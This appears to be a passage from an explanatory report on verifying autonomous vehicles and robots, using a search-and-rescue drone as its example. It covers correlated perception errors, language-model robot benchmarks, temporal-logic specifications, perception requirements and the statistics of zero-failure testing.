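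The radar had measured something moving towards the car's lane, which was all the information the planner needed about Herzberg. But Uber's software made its prediction of her movement depend on how it classified her, and that classification kept changing. Campbell observes that human drivers attend mainly to what an object is when it is far away, and to how close it is when it is about to hit them.

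Planning affects perception too, because the route determines what the sensors record next. Campbell's list of search aircraft failures includes searching only part of an area and losing track of an object when it passes behind a tree or under a bridge. A planner that makes the aircraft fly faster to finish on time may blur the pictures and cause more misses. The planner will still record every cell as searched, even though the search was worse.

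### When a second pass does not help

A second pass can help compensate for an unreliable detector. If the aircraft detects the walker on 90% of passes over the right cell, and misses on different passes are independent, two passes will both miss only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so together they will find the walker 99% of the time.

Now suppose that tree canopy accounts for 8 points of the 10% miss rate, and that a walker hidden by the canopy on one pass is hidden on the other as well. The walker is visible from the air with a probability of 92%. On a single pass the software misses a visible walker with a probability of 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. The chance that two passes find the walker is then

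0.92 × (1 − (0.02 / 0.92)²) ≈ 0.92.

The second pass raises the detection rate from 90% to about 92%, and a hundred more passes would add almost nothing. A test of only single passes could not distinguish this aircraft from one whose misses were independent, because both detect the walker on 90% of single passes.

The difference affects whether the coordinator should cross off an area after a search finds nobody. Suppose the coordinator thought there was an even chance that the walker was in a particular gully. After two passes without a detection, that chance should fall to about 1% if misses are independent, but only to about 7% if the canopy causes most of them. Crossing off the gully may be reasonable at 1%, but could be a serious mistake at 7%.

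A different method of searching can help more than another flight. A ground team that finds only 70% of the people in a cell would raise the combined detection rate to 97% if its misses were independent of the aircraft's. The team finds a smaller share of people than the aircraft does, but trees do not hide the walker from searchers beneath them.

Vehicles that run the same software can also share an error. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 of its driverless taxis because the cars were at increased risk of hitting chains, gates and similar barriers across the road. The cars all had the same weakness, whether in detecting barriers or in judging what they had detected, so a larger fleet offered no protection. But the shared software made the repair easier, because Waymo could correct all the cars with an update.

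### How small errors accumulate

A mission usually requires many decisions, and a low error rate for each can still mean a high error rate overall. If a system makes 1,000 independent decisions, each correct 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting them all right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

So 63% of missions will contain at least one error. If one error is enough to end a mission, a system that is right 999 times in 1,000 will still fail more often than it succeeds.

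Real vehicles may make far more than 1,000 decisions. Sifakis and Harel suggest that a driving system may need to repeat its cycle of perception and decision about every tenth of a second, and that reaching a destination may take hundreds of thousands of cycles. At ten cycles per second, the search aircraft would complete 24,000 cycles in 40 minutes. For 90% of flights to be error-free, it could average no more than about one error per 230,000 cycles, assuming errors are independent.

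Errors are seldom independent. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same ground, so the software tends to get both right or both wrong. This correlation does harm when a system relies on a second look, but it can also increase the share of missions without errors. If the 1,000-decision system made the same number of errors on average, but in bunches of ten, about 90% of its missions would have none, and the rest would be much worse. An operator who knows only the average error rate cannot tell how often missions will go wrong or how badly.

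The chance of recovering from an error matters even more. If the system detects and corrects nine out of ten errors before they do damage, the chance of a mission without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 90%. Reducing the original error rate tenfold would have the same effect. Cornell's car could recover from a needless stop by driving on, which is partly why it finished the race despite braking so often. A helicopter about to touch down, however, has little time to correct its speed.

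Recovery takes time, however. In the same RoboColiseum tests that involved the blocks, researchers removed the feedback on how far each movement had deviated from its target. The robot's success rate at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average time rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. A search aircraft with 40 minutes of battery could not have stayed in the air that long.

### What robots could do in late 2026

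Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes one of the broadest recent tests. Language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten household and industrial tasks, a model had five practice attempts and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. It could keep the notes and code it wrote during practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43.

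The 61% average combines tasks with very different success rates. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt without moving a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also played a melody on a toy piano, added numbers on an abacus and fitted parts on a conveyor without failing. But in 90 attempts, all the models together put only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. An operator who knew only the average would trust the robot too little to cross a room and far too much to load a washing machine.

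Success rates on real robots are lower but rising quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 16 tasks with a two-armed robot, 30 times each. The model succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). Astra also spread out a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

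A language model's success at controlling a robot also depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Underwater vehicles use similar layered control, in which slow software plans the route and fast software steers.

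Higher success rates tend to come from narrower tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements. Humanoid robots running the model sorted loose metal brackets into containers at two Mercedes-Benz plants with a 96% success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). The work was a proof of concept. Google DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, task length or line speed, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026).

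Those details could change what the result means. If 96% is the success rate for a single bracket, and the robot cannot correct its mistakes, it will correctly fill a 20-bracket container only 44% of the time. If 96% is the rate for whole containers, the robot is already close to useful. A plant manager would also want to know whether the robot detects a misplaced bracket or passes it on to the assembly line.

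Language models have planned under easier conditions on Mars. For Perseverance's AI-planned drives in December 2025, engineers could check the route beforehand, and the rover still steered itself around rocks. Slow reasoning does little harm when the plan is for the next day. The drives are good evidence that a language model can produce a usable route when people and other software check it, but little evidence about whether a model can replan alone in a gust of wind.

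### Which limits are shrinking

Software limits are shrinking fast. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measured the share of robot tasks, across five sets, that the best system completed at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Speed and cost lag behind. On the hardest tasks in one test with real robots, the best language model finished only one in ten, and each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees. Playground calculates that the completion rate could rise to nine in ten within a year if the recent pace continues, or to about a quarter at the slower pace of the last two years. Both projections are reasonable and show improvement, but they differ too much to rely on either.

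The Tempe crash was largely this shrinking kind of failure. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the car hit her. Uber had an obvious interest in saying so, but the radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, so the original car already had enough information to react much sooner than it did.

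Better software helps less when the sensors do not record the necessary information. In the RoboColiseum tests, image noise and blocked lenses lowered the scores of all four language models. Better software may handle more noise, and it might have navigated the Ingenuity helicopter by fainter marks in the sand. But if a picture contains no marks, no algorithm can measure the helicopter's motion from it. Operators then need another sensor or a different place to fly.

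Sifakis and Harel argue that better observation cannot completely remove uncertainty about an environment that changes and in which things fail unexpectedly. A camera can record exactly where a pedestrian is standing without revealing whether they will step into the road. Similarly, the walker may wander into a cell ten minutes after the aircraft has searched it and correctly reported it empty. The coordinator will then be wrong if they assume the cell is still empty.

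On the wooded hillside, software that never missed a visible person would raise detection on a single pass only from 90% to 92%, because the trees would still hide the person 8% of the time. The coordinator in the earlier example needed a 95% chance of success to justify sending the autonomous aircraft instead of the helicopter crew standing by. Better detection software could not achieve that over this hillside, but a ground team searching under the trees could.

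## Specifying what counts as mission success

The rescue coordinator wants the aircraft to find the walker. Engineers cannot promise that, because the walker may be under trees or have left the area, but they can promise that the aircraft will search in a certain way under certain conditions. The coordinator can then judge whether that search is worth doing.

### From a wish to a specification

A specification for the search aircraft needs at least six parts:

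| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The camera gets a clear view of at least 95% of the ground in every cell, and the aircraft reports any detection within a minute. |
| Constraints | The aircraft stays at least 30 m above the ground and lands within 40 minutes. |
| Priorities | Avoiding people and other aircraft comes first, then the height rule, then getting home, then searching more cells. |
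| Operating envelope | Daylight, no fog, and wind of up to 10 m per second. |
| Assumptions | The walker stays in one place during the flight, and the terrain map is accurate to within 2 m. |
| Fallback | If the aircraft cannot search every cell, it searches the likeliest ones within reach, flies home and lists the rest. |

The goal is narrower than the coordinator's wish, but the camera's records can show whether the aircraft achieved it. Without a goal, an aircraft that never took off would meet the specification, because it would break neither constraint. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance and colleagues, 2021) likewise treats achieving goals and avoiding hazards as separate properties of a driverless car. A driverless taxi that passed up most safe chances to overtake might never hit anything, but it might also complete too few journeys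 to stay in business.

Priorities matter when the aircraft cannot satisfy every requirement. In *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated drone 20 seconds to reach a goal region behind an obstacle, too little time to fly round it. Their software identified the conflicting requirements, and a language model chose to relax the deadline rather than the goal region. The planner then extended the deadline to 30 seconds. The researchers did not let the model relax obstacle avoidance.

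This method depends on people labelling the safety requirements correctly beforehand. The search aircraft's battery, for example, limits it to 40 minutes. If someone labelled that limit as an ordinary deadline and the software extended it to 50 minutes, the aircraft would come down on the hillside.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which the specification applies. For road vehicles, engineers call it the operational design domain. Leahy and colleagues quote a definition that covers the weather, place, time of day and type of road a driving feature is designed for. If the aircraft leaves ten cells unsearched when the wind reaches 12 m per second, which is outside its envelope, it has not broken its specification, but the coordinator still needs those cells searched.

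The coordinator can check the light and the wind before take-off, but has to assume that the walker will stay put. Engineers of road vehicles have to make many assumptions about other people. The UK Highway Code asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that engineers cannot specify this behaviour without assuming limits on what other drivers might do. If a real driver exceeds those limits, the car's safety guarantee may no longer hold.

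People also have to choose the fallback in advance. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that detects that a car's brakes have weakened. The monitor cannot determine whether the car should brake earlier, avoid hazardous conditions or stop altogether.

### The specification in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. Its main operators are "always", "eventually" and "until". Ping and colleagues use a version called signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and works with measured quantities such as height. In words, the search aircraft's goal and constraints are:

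- At every moment in the 40 minutes, if the aircraft is in the search area, it is at least 30 m above the ground.
- For each of the 100 cells, there is a moment in the 40 minutes by which the camera has had a clear view of it.
- At some moment in the 40 minutes, the aircraft has landed.
- Whenever the software detects a person, the aircraft reports it within one minute.

In symbols, with G for "always", F for "eventually", → for "if … then", ∧ for "and", and *h* for height above the ground, this becomes:

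G₍₀,₄₀₎ (in area → *h* ≥ 30)

∧ F₍₀,₄₀₎ viewed₁ ∧ F₍₀,₄₀₎ viewed₂ ∧ … ∧ F₍₀,₄₀₎ viewed₁₀₀

∧ F₍₀,₄₀₎ landed

∧ G₍₀,₄₀₎ (detection → F₍₀,₁₎ report)

The coordinator originally asked that the aircraft always stay at least 30 m up. Taken literally, that would rule out taking off and landing. Any pilot would understand the exception, but the formula has to include it, so the height rule applies only in the search area.

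Signal temporal logic also gives the margin by which a flight satisfies a rule. For the height rule, the margin is the smallest value of *h* − 30 while the aircraft is in the search area. If its lowest height there is 34 m, the margin is 34 − 30 = 4 m. If it clears a ridge by only 22 m, the margin is −8 m, and a negative margin means the aircraft broke the rule. For an "eventually" rule, the margin is the largest value over the period, because the condition only has to hold once. For several rules joined by "and", the margin is the smallest of their margins. Ping and colleagues' planner looks for a route that balances a large margin against the control effort needed to fly it.

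A combined margin can be misleading when the rules use different units. Suppose the camera covers 97% of the ground in the cell it sees worst, which is 0.02 above the required 95%. The smaller of 4 and 0.02 is 0.02, but that compares metres with a fraction of a cell. Engineers have to put the margins on a common scale for the smallest one to be meaningful.

The margin is also only as accurate as the measurement used to calculate it. If the height sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 4 m, as in the earlier example, a single reading of 34 m leaves about a 16% chance that the aircraft was below 30 m.

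### Rules written for people

Leahy and colleagues note that we expect human decision-makers to do what is "reasonable", and that what seems obviously reasonable to a person is very difficult to write down as requirements. Rule 163 of the Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left promptly without cutting in, is a good example. If *gap* is the distance to the vehicle the car has just passed, "do not cut in" could become

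G (moving left → *gap* ≥ *d*)

and "as soon as you can" could become

G (*gap* ≥ *d* → F₍₀,τ₎ in left lane).

The Highway Code gives no value for the distance *d* or the time τ, so the engineers have to choose both. The formula also lacks exceptions that a driving instructor would allow, such as staying out to pass a second slow vehicle just ahead. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that learners spend much of their driving lessons on special cases like this, and that driving tests check whether they interpret the rules in the same way.

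Harper and colleagues turned parts of Rule 163 and the related Rule 162 into checks that a computer can run on records of a drive. They estimate that a single rule could easily need five to ten checks. For "not get too close to the vehicle you intend to overtake", they chose the Highway Code's stopping distance, which is about 17 m at 25 mph by their formula. This allows for a human driver's reaction time, so it may not suit a computer. Other clauses concern what drivers think. For example, Rule 163 warns drivers not to assume that they can simply follow another overtaking vehicle, but an outside observer cannot check whether a car's software made that assumption.

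Rule 162 requires the road to be "sufficiently clear ahead". To check this, Harper and colleagues calculated how far away an oncoming car must be for relaxed, medium and aggressive styles of overtaking. They then simulated a car passing a parked vehicle at 25 mph. The passing car made the same manoeuvre each time, roughly in the medium style, while the oncoming car's starting distance varied.

| What happened | Distance to oncoming car at the start | Verdict if relaxed | Verdict if medium | Verdict if aggressive |
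|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe pass | 76 m | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Near miss, within 1 m | 58 m | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Head-on collision | 36 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

An inspector who assumed a relaxed style would have rejected a safe manoeuvre, while one who assumed an aggressive style would have accepted a near miss. So even a precise formula can give the wrong verdict if it leaves out the vehicle's planned behaviour.

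### Software that writes the formulas

Few rescue coordinators can write temporal logic, so researchers have tried to translate plain-language instructions into it automatically. In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) built a set of tests that includes search and rescue. When they replaced the relevant phrases in each sentence with placeholders, the best system translated 100% of the search-and-rescue sentences correctly. Accuracy fell to 54.4% when software also had to find the phrases and match them to objects and actions in the robot's world. Matching was the weakest stage. In the warehouse tests, for example, software had to recognise that a "glass for alcoholic beverage" was the item listed as a wine glass.

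Those tests used small models from 2025 or earlier. Schön, Banse and colleagues tested much stronger models in late 2026 for *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). They counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula.

| Translator | Robot errands | Complex nested sentences | Mine rover commands |
|---|---|---|---|
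| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' small model | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |

The small model runs on the robot itself and takes about a second per mine rover command on a cheap single-board computer. It builds each formula by choosing from a fixed list of options, so every formula is well formed. But the formula can still have the wrong meaning, as it did for about one mine rover command in 22. Such an error is hard to notice because the planner can carry out the wrong formula perfectly.

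Narrow training also helps. Ping and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy from 45.2% to 98.0% by training it on 20,000 examples and rewarding correct formulas. But they tested it on sentences from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle a coordinator's hurried radio message.

Long mission descriptions cause further problems. *A Pilot Benchmark for NL-to-FOL Translation in Planetary Exploration* (2026) gave language models full descriptions of planetary missions to translate into first-order logic, a notation for objects and the relations between them. The models tended to leave out critical parts, particularly those late in the text, and to invent relations not in the description. These preliminary results suggest that accuracy on one-sentence commands does not reliably predict accuracy on a full mission brief.

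Operators who cannot read a formula can still check it against examples. English and colleagues supply two short sequences of events with each formula, one that satisfies it and one that violates it. A coordinator could look at similar pairs of flights and would see that the formula was wrong if the software counted a flight through low cloud as a successful search.

### A flight that satisfies every clause and misses the walker

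Ping and colleagues also flew a real drone in a search-and-rescue exercise, with instructions to search three areas within 60 seconds while avoiding five no-fly zones. Their software translated "search" into a formula that required the drone to be inside each area at some moment in the 60 seconds. The drone did this and also detected a victim in one area. But the formula did not require finding anyone, so the flight would have counted as equally successful if the drone had detected nobody.

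The search aircraft's specification is stricter, because the camera must have a clear view of every cell. Suppose the aircraft never goes below 34 m, views all 100 cells and lands at minute 38. The walker is in plain view in one picture, but the software classifies the walker as a rock. The reporting rule applies only when the software detects a person, so the aircraft still satisfies every clause.

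The obvious correction is to replace "detection" with "person in view":

G₍₀,₄₀₎ (person in view → F₍₀,₁₎ report)

This rule is closer to what the coordinator wants, but the aircraft cannot check it during the flight, because it can only detect people through the same software that made the mistake. The rule is also too strict to be useful, because any real detector will sometimes break it. Perception therefore needs its own specification for how often the software may be wrong and about what.

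### Why nobody can define a person in pixels

There are more than 10⁷²⁰⁰⁰ possible colour pictures 100 pixels wide and 100 high. A complete definition of a person would have to divide them all into those that show a person and those that do not. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that almost all such pictures are meaningless, and that nobody can describe which ones make sense.

Even if we define a person as a head, a torso and limbs in certain arrangements, we still have to define a torso in pixels. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem. Logic uses concepts such as "person", but a camera supplies only numbers for brightness and colour. The walker may also be curled up with only a sleeve showing. Engineers use machine learning for this task largely because they cannot write the rule themselves. *VERIFAI* (2019) describes writing a formal specification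 for such perception software as "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

*CAMUS* suggests using a simulator to supply the definition, so that a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws when someone adds one to the scene. This makes precise claims possible, but only about simulated pedestrians. If the simulator never draws anyone under a survival blanket, the coordinator can't use a proof that the software detects every simulated person to judge that case.

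### Substitutes for a definition

Engineers can specify error rates without defining what counts as a person. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) recommends listing the features that affect detection, such as lighting, clothing, posture and how much of the person is hidden. For each driving situation, the specification then sets a detection range, a limit on uncertainty and a time limit.

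*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) similarly specifies success for an emergency braking system. The system's software may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians up to 50 m away, and must locate pedestrians up to 80 m away to within 50 cm of their true position. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive pictures, it may miss a pedestrian up to 80 m away in at most one picture.

The rule about sequences is stricter than it looks. If the software misses a pedestrian in 7% of pictures, and the misses are independent, it will miss them at least twice in

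1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 4.2%

of sequences, which is over four times the limit. The miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3% to comply. Misses that come in runs could break the rule at a lower rate still. A specification that gave only the average miss rate would overlook this, even though a car that loses sight of a pedestrian for half a second may brake too late.

Measuring any of these rates requires test pictures in which people have marked the pedestrians, and these pictures define "pedestrian" by example. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) makes the same point about training data, which it calls an implicit specification. It warns that engineers must check whether the data are correct and complete, but that nobody has a precise standard for completeness. A labelled set is easy to use and compare, but it provides little information about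 anything it leaves out.

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) use human eyesight as the standard for vision software. They had about 2,000 people look for cars in pictures altered in eight ways, including blur, frost and changes in brightness. From the results, they estimated how much a picture could change before people did worse. Under their standard, the software should not do worse within that range either. When they tested 13 image classifiers this way, they found weaknesses that other methods had missed.

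This standard covers many conditions without having to define a car. However, it compares the software's accuracy on altered pictures with its accuracy on the originals, so software that recognised only half the cars in clear pictures could pass if it still recognised half the cars through frost. The standard therefore needs a separate requirement for accuracy on clear pictures.

Some errors can be detected without knowing what the camera was looking at. Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, developed a logic for relations between objects in space and time, partly to allow such checks. One possible rule is that a vehicle should not turn into a bicycle from one frame to the next. This rule would have flagged the changing labels that Uber's software gave Elaine Herzberg before the fatal crash in Tempe.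 It would not flag a consistent error, such as labeling a pedestrian as a rock in every frame.

### Requirements tied to the mission

None of these substitutes says how good perception has to be. That depends on what its errors do to the mission. Suppose the walker is equally likely to be in any of the 100 cells, of which 70 are open, 20 shaded and 10 wooded. The aircraft detects a person in 98% of cases on open ground, 85% in shade and 20% in woods. Its chance of detecting the walker is

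0.70 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 87.6%.

If the coordinator needs 90%, even perfect detection on open ground would raise the total to only 89%. Raising detection in shade to 97% would be just enough, and sending a ground team that finds 70% of people in woods would raise the total to 92.6%. An engineer who knew only the average detection rate might have spent months improving the software on open ground.

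Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021) automate this kind of calculation in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They start with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the software labels each kind of object correctly or as something else. They combine it with the car's control rules to calculate the probability that the car will satisfy a temporal logic formula. In their example, the car must stop if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk and must not stop otherwise.

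Badithela and colleagues found that minimising missed detections, as safety engineers typically try to do, is not always the best way to satisfy the whole specification. A detector that often reports pedestrians who aren't there makes the car stop unnecessarily. If a more sensitive detector raised the search aircraft's false alarms from five to fifteen, and each took a minute to recheck, the extra ten minutes could leave many cells unsearched.

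*Pacti* (2023) works in the opposite direction, starting with the required probability of success and deriving limits on the confusion matrix. These limits give the perception team a target that engineers can check on a test set. However, the method of Badithela and colleagues assumes that errors at successive moments are independent, so the calculated probability of success will be too high where trees hide the walker on every pass.

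### Dividing a requirement among components

Engineers also have to translate a requirement for the whole system into requirements for its parts. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car that must have fewer than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Testing this directly would mean putting the unverified car on the road for a very long time, so engineers instead work out how reliable the sensors, controls and other parts must be for the whole car to meet the target.

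The search aircraft's height rule is simple enough to divide by hand. The planner already has to add 9.3 m to the 30 m to allow for the height sensor's errors. Suppose the flight controller can keep the aircraft within 5 m of its planned height in any wind the specification covers. The planner must then aim for at least

30 + 9.3 + 5 = 44.3 m

to have a 99% chance of keeping the rule at any given moment. Each part relies on the promises of the others. If someone fits a cheaper sensor, a flight planned at 45 m may break the rule even though the planner and controller work exactly as before.

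Perception is harder to divide up. Leahy and colleagues illustrate this with the rule "if you see a pedestrian, stop at least ten feet away". Seeing involves sensor signals, deciding involves concepts such as "pedestrian", and stopping involves brakes and tyres. Engineers may be able to verify each part, but the results are hard to connect because they are about different kinds of things.

An engineer interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) also said that precise specifications for every function of a driving system were hard to write, although teams had some high-level measures of safety and comfort. Another described running several detection algorithms in parallel because they were very unlikely to all miss the same pedestrian. Each algorithm can then have a less strict requirement. As with repeated passes over the trees, however, the gain is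 small if the algorithms tend to miss the same people.

### Whether an open world defeats any specification

Leahy and colleagues warn that real environments contain "unknown unknowns", which the system's designers did not anticipate. A sceptic can conclude that no specification for an open environment will ever be complete, and that meeting an incomplete specification proves little.

*Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020) provides evidence for this view. Costello broke down how naval helicopter pilots land in a confined area and turned the steps into a formal specification. For example, a landing site is invalid if the wind there is above the limit. Costello also analysed flight tests in which an autonomous system performed this task successfully in controlled conditions, but could not complete it in unanticipated conditions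 where a pilot would have used judgement.

One reply is to narrow the operating envelope. Abeywickrama and colleagues note that most driverless systems under consideration for use depend on a carefully limited domain, because this makes it feasible to specify their behaviour. A narrower envelope also means the system can do less. Restricting the Ingenuity helicopter to textured ground would have kept it away from the sand ripples where it crashed, but also from much of the terrain it crossed successfully. The operator also has to know when conditions fall outside the envelope, and a coordinator who measures the wind in the car park may not know how strong it is over the ridge.

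Ranking the rules helps with conflicts that nobody foresaw. Suppose a helicopter suddenly approaches, and the search aircraft can avoid it only by descending to 25 m. The search aircraft should descend, because avoiding other aircraft ranks above the height rule. The designers of automatic ground-collision avoidance for fighter jets also ranked their principles.

However, a strict ranking can make a system useless. If getting home always outranks searching, the aircraft should turn back as soon as searching another cell adds any risk. Engineers can avoid this by defining when the higher rule is satisfied. For example, the aircraft could be allowed to search while its battery holds more than the energy needed for the flight home plus 20%.

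Fallbacks are the best reply to the sceptic because they can respond to an effect without anyone having listed its causes. The battery rule could be

G (energy ≤ 1.2 × energy needed to get home → F₍₀,₁₎ heading home).

It applies whether a headwind, an old battery or ice on the propellers has used up the energy, even if the engineers never considered ice. However, their estimate of the energy required must be accurate, and the aircraft must still be able to fly.

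A fallback can respond only to what the aircraft can measure. The sensors detect low energy and lost height but usually not a missed walker, so fallbacks do more to prevent crashes than failed searches. If the walker is lying under a silver blanket of a kind missing from the software's training data, the aircraft will finish the search, land on time and report nothing unusual. To allow for such misses, the coordinator needs to know how often the aircraft has failed to find people in similar conditions.

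## What a record of successful trials proves

Real searches are a poor source for that figure, because the rescue team often doesn't learn that the aircraft missed a walker. The team can get a better estimate by hiding a volunteer, keeping the position secret from the coordinator and flying the mission. A trial succeeds if the aircraft finds the volunteer and meets the rest of its specification. How much a run of successes proves depends on its length and on how closely the trials resemble real searches.

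### How many successes are enough

If each mission succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *p*ⁿ. An aircraft that succeeds only 90% of the time has a 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% chance of ten straight successes, so ten successes are weak evidence that it does any better. To rule out luck, the team can choose *n* so that an aircraft with a success rate of only *p* would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

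*p*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln *p*.

For *p* = 0.95 this gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 successes. Engineers call this a zero-failure test.

| Success rate to show with 95% confidence | Successes in a row | Flying time at 40 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 19 hours |
| 95% | 59 | 39 hours |
| 99% | 299 | 199 hours |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 1,997 hours |

The number of successful trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate the operator will tolerate, so showing that the failure rate is a tenth as high takes ten times as many trials. "95% confidence" describes the test and means that if a team tested many aircraft with success rates below 95%, fewer than one in 20 would pass.

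Good aircraft often fail the test too. One that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 55% chance of 59 straight successes. The team can instead allow one failure, but must then fly more trials. The chance of at most one failure is

*p*ⁿ + *n*(1 − *p*)*p*ⁿ⁻¹,

which for *p* = 0.95 first falls below 5% at *n* = 93. The 99% aircraft would pass this longer test 76% of the time.

The team has to choose between the tests beforehand. If it plans 59 flights and extends the series to 93 only after seeing one failure, an aircraft that succeeds on 95% of flights has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from just under 5% to about 7.5%. A manufacturer that ran the whole 59-flight test 20 times with such an aircraft would have a 63% chance of at least one perfect series to advertise. A coordinator who sees a perfect record should therefore ask how many other series the manufacturer flew.

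### The chance that the next mission succeeds

A coordinator about to launch wants to know how likely this mission is to succeed, which a confidence level does not provide. Bayesian statistics does, but it needs a prior, meaning a judgement made before the trials of how probable each possible success rate is. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The average of *p*ⁿ over all these rates is 1 / (*n* + 1). After *n* successes, the chance that the next *m* missions all succeed is therefore

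(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If the only evidence is *n* successes in *n* missions, the chance that the next mission succeeds is (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies this formula to the record of a software development method. After 59 successes, the next mission has a 60/61 ≈ 98% chance of success, but the chance that the next 59 all succeed is only 60/119, or just over half. In general, a perfect record leaves about an even chance of another perfect record of the same length. Littlewood and Strigini derive the same result for hours of operation. With no other evidence, someone who wants an even chance of a billion hours without a failure must first observe a billion hours without one.

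The uniform prior is pessimistic for a well-designed aircraft, because before the first flight it gives a 95% probability that the success rate is below 95%. Even so, 58 successes without a failure give a 95% probability that the rate is above 95%, while the zero-failure test needs 59. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the prior is very strong, and that a strong prior needs a scientific basis.

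### What the arithmetic assumes

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the aircraft stays the same, and that the trials are a random sample of the missions it will fly in use.

Trials are rarely independent. Suppose the team flies ten trials a day for six days, and each day's weather makes all ten succeed or all ten fail. The 60 flights then amount to only six independent trials. If 95% of days are good, the aircraft has a 74% chance of a perfect record, compared with less than 5% if each flight independently had a 95% chance of success.

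Aircraft also change, because engineers correct faults and add features. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of how software improves rest on the assumption that every fix works, although a bad fix can make the software worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure. Strictly speaking, the count of successful trials should restart after every update.

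The mix of trials matters at least as much, and it may differ from the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in real use. The search aircraft detected 98% of people on open ground but only 87.6% over the whole search area, which included shade and woods. If the team hid its volunteers only on open ground, where they are easiest to place and collect, the aircraft would have a 30% chance of detecting all 59. If the team spread them in proportion to the terrain, the chance would be about 1 in 2,500. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

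An opponent can deliberately change how often a system meets the conditions it handles badly. Suppose a military drone detects every vehicle except those under a certain kind of netting, which covers one vehicle in a hundred. Trials with that mix of vehicles would show a 99% detection rate, but if the enemy learned about the weakness and put the netting over every vehicle, the drone would detect none of them.

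### Whether sampling missions can work at all

Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, conclude that statistical sampling of missions will not work. They wrote the study for the US Department of Defense at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation. Their argument has four steps:

1. An autonomous system's decision depends on its sensor inputs, its memory, the mission and the actions open to it. These combine in far too many ways for anyone to test them all.
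2. A small change in the inputs can greatly change the decision, so success in one situation may be poor evidence about a similar one.
3. Testers could try a random sample of situations instead, but they would have to know how often each occurs. For autonomous systems they probably will not, even when there is no adversary.
4. Tests that look only at whether missions succeed therefore cannot establish that the system's decisions are dependable.

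The number of possible situations is a weaker objection than it seems. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters is about as informative in a large country as in a small one, and the zero-failure formula likewise has no term for the number of possible situations. Abrupt changes between similar situations do not invalidate a random sample either, but they do make it risky to extrapolate from a test to conditions the sample left out. The argument therefore depends mainly on the profile being unknown.

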